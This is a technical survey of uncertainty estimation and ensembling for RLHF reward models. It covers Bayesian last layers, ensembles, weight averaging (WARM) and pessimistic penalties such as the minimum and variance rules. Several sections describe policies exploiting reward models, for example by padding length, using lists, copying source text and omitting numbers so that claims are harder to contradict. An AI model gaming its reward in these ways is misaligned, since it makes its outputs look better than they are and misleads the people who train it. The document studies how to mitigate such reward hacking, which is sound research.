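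Replacing the labels with a reward model's scores moves the problem into the reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to reproduce such scores and reports significantly better results than DPO on biased preference data. But a reward model trained on the same labellers' choices, where seven in ten preferred B, would also score B higher.

Trusted judgements can distinguish the two cases, since about 90% of them would favour A in the first and 30% in the second. These judgements must come from people who do not share the mistake. An expert who is also misled by confident writing would judge B to be better, and the correction would then preserve the error.

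## Measuring how unsure a reward model is

Trusted judgements are expensive, so it would help to know which of a reward model's scores need checking. The scores alone do not show this. If two answers get the same score, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. Labellers may have judged thousands of similar pairs and split evenly, or the training data may contain nothing similar. More labels would improve the prediction only in the second case.

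A large margin between two scores doesn't show that the reward model is sure of them, because it outputs a number for every answer, however unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise answer a score of 8 and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords a score of 20. Some training algorithms compare each score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, which is 9 in this example. Training then makes the concise answer less likely and the long one more likely, even if the 20 was little more than a guess.

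Predictions from several models can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If p is the probability that one model gives to a label for A, and p̄ is the average over all the models, the variance of the next label is

p̄(1 − p̄) = (variance of p between models) + (average of p(1 − p))

The variance between the models' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the average of p(1 − p) measures aleatoric uncertainty. If every model predicts 0.5, the total of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric. If half the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that total is epistemic.

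### How the estimators work

The most direct method is to train several reward models separately and measure how much their scores for an answer differ. The average score is the reward, and the standard deviation of the scores is the uncertainty, u. The models start from different random values or are trained on different samples of the data, so their scores should be similar where the data clearly determine the score and differ elsewhere.

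A version that needs less compute uses one shared language model to turn each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Several small networks, called heads, each turn the embedding into a score, so none of them can use information that the embedding leaves out.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) allows more variety among the members of an ensemble. It keeps the language model's original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to them. Each member has its own matrices, so the members process the text itself differently.

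Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to reduce overfitting. If developers leave it on at test time and repeat the calculation, a single trained model gives a range of scores. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites earlier evidence that this range poorly approximates the model's real uncertainty.

A Bayesian last layer needs no ensemble. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, r = wᵀz, where z is the embedding and w the list of weights. The method estimates a normal distribution of plausible weights around the best ones, which gives the uncertainty of an answer's reward:

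u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ ddᵀ

Here d is the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers in one training pair, and Σ adds up the products ddᵀ over all pairs. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix H measures how much evidence the data contain about each way two embeddings can differ, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior assumption that the weights are near zero. The full formula also gives more weight to closely matched pairs, but developers can leave this out to save computation.

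Suppose the embedding has only two entries, correctness and polish, each 0 or 1, and λ = 1. In each of 1,000 training pairs, one answer is both correct and polished and the other is neither. We get the uncertainty of a margin by replacing z with the difference between the two answers' embeddings. The uncertainty is 0.03 for another pair of the same kind. For answer A (correct but plain) against answer B (polished but wrong), it is 1.41, the same as before training, because no training pair compares a correct but plain answer with a polished but wrong one.

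A reward model can also output a mean and a variance for each answer, as in distributional preference learning. The variance describes how much the labels vary, but this estimate is unreliable for unfamiliar answers. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) therefore train several such models and use the differences between their outputs to measure epistemic uncertainty.

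| Method | Uncertainty it estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | Epistemic | Five models cost five times as much to train, store and run |
| Small heads | Epistemic | One pass through the language model, plus many small calculations |
| LoRA adapters | Epistemic | One stored language model, but a full pass for each adapter |
| Dropout at test time | Epistemic, roughly | One model to train, with repeated calculations from the dropout layer onwards |
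| Bayesian last layer | Epistemic | One pass, plus a matrix of about 17 million entries for an embedding of 4,096 numbers |
| Mean and variance | Aleatoric | One extra output |

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Developers have to align the zero points of an ensemble's reward models before comparing their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins, the differences between scores, so one model may score responses A and B at 2.2 and 0 while another scores them at 12.2 and 10. The margin is 2.2 in both cases, but the standard deviation of the two scores for A is 7.1, which would make A's score look extremely uncertain.

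*RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty estimators, describes centring as a crucial step that developers often overlook. It adds a charge to each member's loss for every training pair:

γ · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. For any margin, the penalty is lowest when the two scores average zero. Both members then score A at 1.1 and B at −1.1, and the false uncertainty disappears. Because the penalty applies only to training pairs, the members' zero points can still differ on unfamiliar prompts. Comparing margins instead of scores avoids this problem, since each member's zero point cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

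### Checking the estimates

Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Predictions are grouped by probability, and each group is weighted by its size. Suppose a reward model gives the answer it scores higher a 90% chance of being chosen on 60 pairs, and labellers choose that answer on 48 of them, or 80%. On another 40 pairs it predicts 60%, and labellers choose the higher-scored answer on 24, or 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

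If preference data always list the chosen answer first, the observed frequency is 100% in every group, whatever the model predicts. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* avoids this problem by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite outcomes.

Calibration error tests the predicted probability of a label, but not u. *RewardUQ* also tests u by using it to form a confidence interval around each score, r ± c·u, where the developer chooses the multiplier c. Suppose A scores 1.1 and B scores −1.1, with c = 2 and u = 0.3 for both. A's interval runs from 0.5 to 1.7 and B's from −1.7 to −0.5. The intervals do not overlap, so the prediction counts as confident. The margin is between 1.0 and 3.4, so the probability of choosing A is between 73% and 97%. If u is 0.6 instead, the intervals overlap and the probability is between 45% and 99%.

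A second measure, bound calibration error, penalises observed frequencies that fall outside these limits. A model could score perfectly by always giving limits of 0% and 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside one that rewards narrow intervals.

Pan and colleagues use a reward model that predicts several quantiles of an answer's numerical rating, such as the value that 90% of ratings fall below. They then find how wide the intervals must be to contain 90% of the ratings in a held-out set. This guarantees 90% coverage on average for new answers from the same distribution. They accept that the guarantee may fail when training moves the policy far from that distribution, which is when a warning would be most useful. The intervals also describe the recorded ratings, including any mistakes in them.

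To test whether predictions with low uncertainty were more reliable, they measured errors on the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty. On HelpSteer, the average squared error was 0.611 for a random half, 0.437 with dropout, 0.433 with separately trained models and 0.387 with their own method. These differences reflect the accuracy of each method's predictions as well as the quality of its uncertainty estimates. They report no results from training a policy.

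### Which estimator works best

*RewardUQ* compared 20 small heads, 8 LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout with 20 random patterns on a model trained with DPO. It did not test separately trained models or models that output a variance.

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. The Skywork models were built from Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. Because of the cost, the researchers tested LoRA and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the dataset for the Tulu 3 model (273,000), and tested the resulting models on RewardBench.

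They ranked the methods with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that are confident. Suppose a model orders 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of its 20 mistakes. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36, or 0.37. An equally accurate model that is confident about every pair scores 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40. Because the score can be higher for a model that is confident about everything, a high rank is weak evidence of useful uncertainty estimates.

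The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but it scored below the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small heads both leave the language model unchanged, and both did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adjust the language model.

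Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Most methods had calibration errors below 0.10, but the small heads' bound calibration error rose sharply on the largest Qwen3 model.

The results support starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. Part of the benefit is higher accuracy, which also raises the ranking score. Such a model may carry biases from its earlier training, and every head that uses its embeddings would share them.

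*RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to a better policy. The researchers deliberately left out policy training to study the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning. The rankings therefore do not show that the top-ranked estimator would prevent the most overoptimisation.

### Whether disagreement reveals mistakes

An early test of uncertainty estimates for language reward models had discouraging results. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble to choose which pairs of Reddit summaries to label. All the members started from the same 417-million-parameter language model, but each had a new random final layer and trained on a different random half of the data.

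At each step, the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random and obtained a label for the pair it scored as most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the pairs on which the ensemble members disagreed most did no better than choosing at random. Two other rules also failed, including one that chose the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. Gleave and Irving suspect that this rule favoured pairs on which people disagree, where one more label does little to improve the model.

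To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, they replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true probability for every pair, so they could compare the ensemble's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions with more disagreement always had larger errors.

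The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its models did not reliably show which predictions were badly wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from a single pretrained model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had used a similar ensemble but trained its networks from scratch, and it helped on about three-quarters of their robot and Atari tasks. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) later confirmed that shared pretraining data limits how much reward models differ.

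Since 2022, developers have gained uncertainty estimators that need less compute and starting models that have already learned from millions of preferences. *RewardUQ* trains its small heads with a loss term that keeps each one near its own random starting point, so that the heads stay varied. The evidence on choosing data is still mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new selection rule consistently beat existing ones on reward-model accuracy and best-of-n. Zhou and Biyik's method, which tracks uncertainty in only a small set of directions in which a network's weights can change, matched or beat four other Bayesian methods in simulated control tasks.

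With modern chat models, however, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing which pairs to label did not consistently improve win rates over random selection. The experiments used DPO with new labels collected during training, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Choosing the pairs made each cycle take about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some severe losses of general ability in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The selection rule used the policy's probabilities instead of an ensemble, so better estimates of epistemic uncertainty could still help.

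### A Bayesian reward built from sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into the structure of the reward. Their model describes each answer by the non-negative strengths of 1,024 factors. It multiplies each strength by a weight that is the same for all answers, then adds up the results.

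The strengths and the shared weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. Variation in an answer's strengths represents aleatoric uncertainty, and variation in the shared weights represents epistemic uncertainty. A penalty pushes most strengths and weights toward zero, which should make the model rely less on incidental features such as length. Training a model with 8 billion parameters with this method took 11.86 hours, compared with 11.70 for an ordinary reward model.

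The researchers tested the method's resistance to wrong labels by training on 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, with and without 25% label noise. These are the accuracies for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Test set | Ordinary model, original labels | Ordinary model, 25% noise | Bayesian model, original labels | Bayesian model, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8% | 66.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
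| HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 61.5% | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

The Bayesian model was more accurate on every test, but label noise sometimes lowered its accuracy more. On RewardBench it lost 4.9 points, while the ordinary model lost 3.4. With the newer Gemma 2, the ordinary model lost 8.2 points on RewardBench and the Bayesian model gained 0.9. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved the Bayesian model, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

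The noise tests measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the model was more uncertain about the pairs it got wrong. The gains could come from the sparse structure even if the uncertainty estimates were poor.

Duan and colleagues also used a larger version to train two Llama 3 policies with PPO. Across eight benchmarks, the first policy's average rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, with about two-thirds of that gain coming from a single trivia test. The second policy's average rose from 62.1% to 62.3%. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores. The paper reports lower starting averages, which do not match those scores and make both gains look larger. In a small blind comparison, two human experts preferred the first trained policy to the original model in 51% of judgements and the original in 31%.

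### Confident mistakes

The Bayesian last layer example also shows how a model can be confidently wrong. The layer assigned high uncertainty to the margin between A and B because the embedding had separate entries for correctness and polish. If the embedding recorded only polish, A and B would differ only in a feature that also differed in all 1,000 training pairs. The uncertainty would be 0.03, and if 90% of the labels had favoured the polished answers, B would score about 2.20 higher than A.

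Errors that most labellers share can have the same effect even when the embedding is good. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pairs do compare a correct but plain answer with a polished but wrong one, and seven in ten labellers choose the wrong answer. The learned margin is about −0.85, with an uncertainty of only 0.14. Reversing a label changes the sign of d but not ddᵀ, so in the simplified formula u depends on which comparisons the data contain and would be the same if every label were reversed.

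The members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake on unfamiliar answers. If every member has learned to reward length, they may agree on a high score for an answer far longer than any in the training data.

The sparse weights in Duan and colleagues' model are meant to suppress this kind of bias. They tested it on pairs from RM-Bench in which the wrong answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary model. But accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still preferred the wrong answer in most pairs.

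Uncertainty is a useful safeguard only if it is high where the reward model's errors are large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that some function of the uncertainty limits the reward's error. Gleave and Irving's correlation of at most 0.36 suggests that the link between uncertainty and error was weak in their ensembles, and a bias that runs through all the data can remove it entirely.

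## Averaging over several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, the average of their scores should be more accurate than a typical score from one of them. An answer that one model overrates usually gets an ordinary score from the others, which lowers its average. Averaging helps less when the models often make the same mistake.

### What averaging removes

Suppose K reward models score the same answer. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

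[Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] / K² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Adding models shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/K. With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average is 0.68σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6σ². If the errors were independent, five models would bring it down to 0.2σ².

In the earlier best-of-16 example, true quality and the reward model's error both had a standard deviation of 1. Averaging would change the result as follows:

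| Scores used to choose among 16 answers | Error variance | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Five models, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited models, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Five models, independent errors | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Perfect scores | 0 | 1.77 |

Accuracy on preference pairs levels off in the same way, according to a formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026). If each model orders 70% of pairs correctly, the average of five independent models orders 88% correctly. If the models have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, averaging five gives 74%, and averaging an unlimited number gives only 75%.

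*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward model as a random draw from one training procedure. It proves that as the number of models, K, grows, the policy trained on their average approaches the policy that the procedure's expected reward would produce. The gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so using four times as many models roughly halves the upper bound on the gap. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and perfect optimisation, and in the worst case the bound's constant grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

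The expected reward can be wrong. When seven labellers in ten choose the wrong answer B, averaging removes each model's individual error but leaves the learned margin of −0.85, which favours B.

Averaging also reduces, but does not remove, an error that only one model makes. If one of five reward models overrates an answer by 10, the average still overrates it by 2, which at β = 0.5 multiplies the answer's odds by about 55. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) observed this problem in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers. Averaging five reward models that differed only in their random seeds gave better answers than a single model, but with 25% of the labels flipped, true quality still fell when they sampled enough answers. This is one argument for using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

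### Models that match on test data but not on optimised answers

Reward models can be underspecified, meaning that their training data doesn't determine how they score new answers. For example, a model that rewards correctness and one that rewards polish may fit the same labels equally well but score new answers differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google measured underspecification on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in the HH-RLHF dialogues, and summarising news articles without adding false claims. The reward models for the news task were trained to judge whether one text follows from another, rather than on preference labels.

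The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on summaries that one of them had selected. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winners an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models that shared its pretraining gave the same winners 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Rescoring the winners with a differently pretrained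 model therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain, while rescoring them with a model that shared the same pretraining removed about a ninth.

The reward models' top choices from the same 16 summaries also often differed. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two with shared pretraining. Training a policy further reduced the correlation between the models' rankings, especially with a weak KL penalty.

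Averaging can exploit these differences. In best-of-64 selection on Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the initial policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with five that differed in pretraining seed. In best-of-32 selection on the dialogues, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

The gap was wider when the researchers trained policies against the smallest reward models. This table gives the average reward on the dialogues, as scored by a larger T5 model:

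| KL penalty β | One reward model | Average of five fine-tuning seeds | Average of five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to familiar answers and the choice of ensemble hardly matters. Weakening the penalty immediately made the single model's policy worse. With the ensemble that used different pretraining, the penalty could be weakened further before quality fell, but the policy also declined at β = 0.025. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, none of the three policies declined at β = 0.025.

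The larger T5 judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their faults. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, as a judge. Its judgements confirmed that both kinds of ensemble beat single models in best-of-n. The advantage of different pretraining over different fine-tuning was clear for Reddit summaries but not for the dialogues. PaLM 2's judgements also showed more overoptimisation in the trained policies than the T5 judge's did.

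### Exploits that every member rewards

Some faults remained even in ensembles whose members had different pretraining. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected answers were formatted as lists, so there was no obvious preference for lists in the labels. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same happened when the policy was trained against a single member, for three of the five members.

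On Reddit posts, the policy's summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source. Here the labels did slightly favour longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both. On news articles, the policy learned to leave out numbers. "Several people were hurt" is harder to contradict than "12 people were hurt", so every model in the ensemble rewarded the vaguer text. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, probably because all the models rewarded the same simple strategy.

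*Helping or Herding?* suggests that the reward models in an ensemble differ mostly near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. They may all extend the same pattern in the same way to the unfamiliar answers that optimisation favours.

### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Scoring an answer with five separate models takes five times the memory and computation. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this cost by averaging the models' weights, the adjustable numbers inside each network. If M fine-tuned reward models have weights φ₁ to φ_M, the combined model uses

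φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging the weights of several reward models fails when the models were trained separately from scratch. Two such networks can perform the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so averaging their weights position by position mixes unrelated units. Copies of one pretrained model start with the same units in the same places, and fine-tuning changes their weights only slightly. For small enough changes, a network's output is almost a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the models' scores.

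Ramé and colleagues tested this by blending pairs of reward models in different proportions. Each blend was at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportions, a property called linear mode connectivity. Averaging helps only if the models differ, so the researchers varied the order of the data, the learning rate and the amount of dropout, and started the models from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. A developer still has to train all M models, but the averaged model takes no more computation to run than a single one.

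The researchers also swapped 25% of the training labels. Averaging weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging scores did, and was slightly worse on the correct training labels. It did better on summaries from new policies, though by less than one percentage point in the pair of models they plotted.

They explain the difference with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction p of training runs learn to use some feature, averaging the models' scores makes that feature's influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². Suppose 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn a quirk that fits some wrong labels. Averaging scores then gives the useful feature 4.5 times as much influence as the quirk, and averaging weights gives it about 20 times as much.

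The same formula implies that averaging weights favours features the runs share, including biases. If every run learns to reward polish and only 30% learn to reward correctness, averaging reduces the relative importance of correctness from 0.3 to 0.09. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the combined one probably will too.

On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with the averaged weights of six reward models beat the policy trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same large language model that had produced the training labels, so the result is evidence that averaging recovers the labeller's preferences more reliably, not that those preferences are correct. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual decline in performance but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. Averaging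 weights also beat averaging scores, but the researchers tested score averaging with only two models because it requires more computation.

A weight-averaged model gives only one score per answer, so it provides no measure of how much the original models disagree. Hahami and colleagues describe the method as trading that information for robustness. A developer could keep the original models and run them too, but the method is meant to avoid running several models. The models being averaged must also share an architecture and a pretrained starting point, which rules out the ensembles that did best in *Helping or Herding?*.

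### Errors in the answer finally selected

The variance formula describes errors on typical answers, but optimisation favours unusual ones. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive limits for the answer the ensemble selects. They write each model's score as the true quality, plus an offset that is the same for all answers to a prompt, plus an error that varies between answers. The offset cannot change which answer is selected, so the analysis below omits it.

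They assume that the errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, which means that any weighted sum of them has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known variance. Let v be that variance for the average score. If the system selects the highest-scoring of n answers, then on average

score of the winner − its true quality ≤ √(2v log n)

quality of the best answer − quality of the winner ≤ 2√(2v log n)

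The second limit holds because the winner scores at least as high as the truly best answer. Any shortfall in the winner's quality can therefore be no larger than the difference between the two answers' errors, which is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the n answers.

With 16 answers, reducing v from 1 to 0.68 lowers the limit on overstatement from 2.35 to 1.94. The limits are loose, partly because the theorem also covers errors that depend on true quality. In the normal example above, five models with a correlation of 0.6 overstate the winner by 0.93 on average, against a limit of 1.94, and the loss of quality is about 0.40, against a limit of 3.88. The theorem does not cover the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. It covers an adaptive search only if the assumption still holds after each step, which may fail when a policy trains against the ensemble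 for a long time.

The analysis also shows what disagreement can detect. With equal variances and correlations, the expected variance between the members' scores is

σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

For five models and a correlation of 0.6, the disagreement is 0.32σ². Averaging leaves the other 0.68σ² of the total σ², so disagreement measures exactly the part of the error that averaging removes. The rest can't be calculated from the scores alone. If five reward models all score B 2 points above A, B may be better by 2, or the answers may be equally good and all five models may share an error of 2.

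Afrin and Shihab first checked their limits in 120 simulated settings with normal errors, and no average exceeded its limit. They then tested five real reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and only about 3% of its answers were right. On 120 test problems, a perfect selector would have found a correct answer for 37% of them. Averaging the five models' scores found a correct answer for 10.0%, and the best single model did so for 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging beat the mean result of the five single models by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the other rules for combining the scores clearly selected better answers than the plain average, but the task was so hard for the small model that few problems could separate the rules.

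In another test, four reward models from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation a little above 0.5. When the models were used to choose among 32 answers from one small generator, the four-model average overstated the quality of the chosen answer by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single model. Averaging reduced the loss of quality by less, from 1.80 to 1.62.

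These estimates may exaggerate the correlation. The researchers used another reward model as the reference for measuring errors, so that model's own mistakes appear as an error shared by all four members. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the reference adds independent noise with half the variance of a member's error, the measured correlation is 0.53. Comparing errors against two independent references would remove this effect. But the two references they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is unclear whether both measured quality. The correction worked in simulations, but it is unknown how useful it is on real chat answers.

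### Making the members differ

Training ensemble members on different data can reduce the correlation between their errors. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) trained several copies of one language model on separate parts of a mathematics dataset. A measure of how much their solutions differed in meaning rose from 0.026 to 0.087 in the first fifth of training, then stayed about the same. Combining the copies also had a measurable benefit. But these models rewarded their own mathematical answers, so the result may not apply to models of human preferences.

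Splitting a dataset also leaves each member with less training data. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because smaller samples produced worse reward models. If splitting raised each member's error variance by half, the correlation between five members' errors would have to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.32 for their average to improve.

Using different base models also adds variety to an ensemble, because a reward model inherits some of its biases from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found this with Llama and Gemma. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model's family. Members with the same base would share such a bias. If an ensemble had five members with bases from different families, each family's bias would have only a fifth of its original effect on the average.

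Direct evidence that mixing base models reduces shared error is limited. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding a text-only Qwen3 model to an ensemble of models for text and images raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. The new model may have helped because it was good at text, whether or not its errors were different. Afrin and Shihab cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges from seven families were together worth only about two independent votes. The comparison of seeds in *Helping or Herding?* is better evidence that diversity helps, because the members had the same design and nearly the same accuracy. However, copying that approach is expensive because it requires pretraining every member from scratch.

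The members of an ensemble can be trained to differ. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds an ensemble of eight reward models so that the share of members preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. The ensemble matched people's votes more closely than any single model that always picks one winner could. Its members represent different tastes, so their disagreement is not a sign of error, and averaging their scores would blur the differences the method is meant to capture.

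In all these methods, the reward models can still share the same faulty labels. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of items, gives its reward models different starting weights and different batches of data, but notes that bias shared by all of them remains. Ramé and colleagues suggest, but did not test, combining reward models trained on labels from different groups of people. If 70% of one group choose the wrong answer B and 90% of another choose the correct answer A, the two models learn margins for A of −0.85 and 2.20, and the average of 0.67 favours A.

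## Penalising uncertain rewards

Averaging the scores of several reward models only reduces an error that one of them makes, so training can still exploit it. Pessimistic methods go further and lower an answer's reward when its score is uncertain. An undeserved penalty may make the policy miss a good answer, but this does less harm than an undeserved high score, which trains the policy to keep writing bad ones.

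### The minimum and the variance penalty

The simplest pessimistic rule gives an answer the lowest score that any of the K models assigns it:

reward = min(r₁, …, r_K)

The policy can then earn a high reward only from answers that every model scores highly. A gentler rule subtracts a multiple of the variance between the scores from their mean:

reward = mean − λ × variance

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five reward models with a common zero point score three answers to the same prompt. All five give the first answer, "agreed", a score of 3. Four give the second answer, "disputed", a score of 5, and one gives it −1. All five give the third answer a score of 5, although its true value is much lower.

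| Rule | Agreed answer | Disputed answer | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Minimum | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 3 | 0.2 | 5 |

The disputed answer has the higher mean, but its variance of 7.2 reduces its reward by 3.6 points, so both pessimistic rules rank the agreed answer above it. This is an improvement only if the one outlying score is correct. Neither rule lowers the reward of the shared mistake, because the models all give it the same score.

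A penalty changes the ranking only when some answers are more uncertain than others, because equal variance would lower every answer's reward by the same amount. The penalty's usefulness therefore depends on how well disagreement predicts error, and Gleave and Irving found only a weak link between the two.

Taking the minimum becomes harsher as the ensemble grows. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below. The variance penalty depends on the units of the reward, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A lower confidence bound avoids both problems by subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. With a multiple of 1, the disputed answer scores 1.12. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists several methods that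 use such bounds.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all come from a single expression:

reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the models' scores. To derive the formula, imagine an adversary who wants the answer to look as bad as possible and can change how much weight each model gets. Moving away from equal weights costs β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. With weights qᵢ that add up to one, the adversary minimises

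Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(Kqᵢ)

The adversary's best choice is to make each weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/β), so the lowest scores get the most weight. Substituting these weights into the sum cancels the individual scores and leaves the formula. For the disputed answer at β = 1, the adversary puts 99% of the weight on the model that gave −1. The weighted average falls to −0.94, and adding the penalty of 1.54 for changing the weights gives a reward of 0.60. The agreed answer keeps its reward of 3, because reweighting identical scores changes nothing.

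When β is large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, which averages to 1 − mean/β. The logarithm of that average is close to −mean/β, and multiplying by −β gives the mean.

When β is small, the average depends mostly on the lowest score. The result always lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus β log K, so it approaches the lowest score as β shrinks to zero.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). The formula then gives exactly

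reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions this is only an approximation, and a poor one when β is small:

| β | Disputed answer, full formula | Disputed answer, mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.48 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −32.2 |

A reward of −32.2 makes no sense, because no weighted average of the five scores could be below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure but still recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles, because they have too few scores to estimate anything more detailed. Even the variance, when estimated from five models, has a relative error of about 71%.

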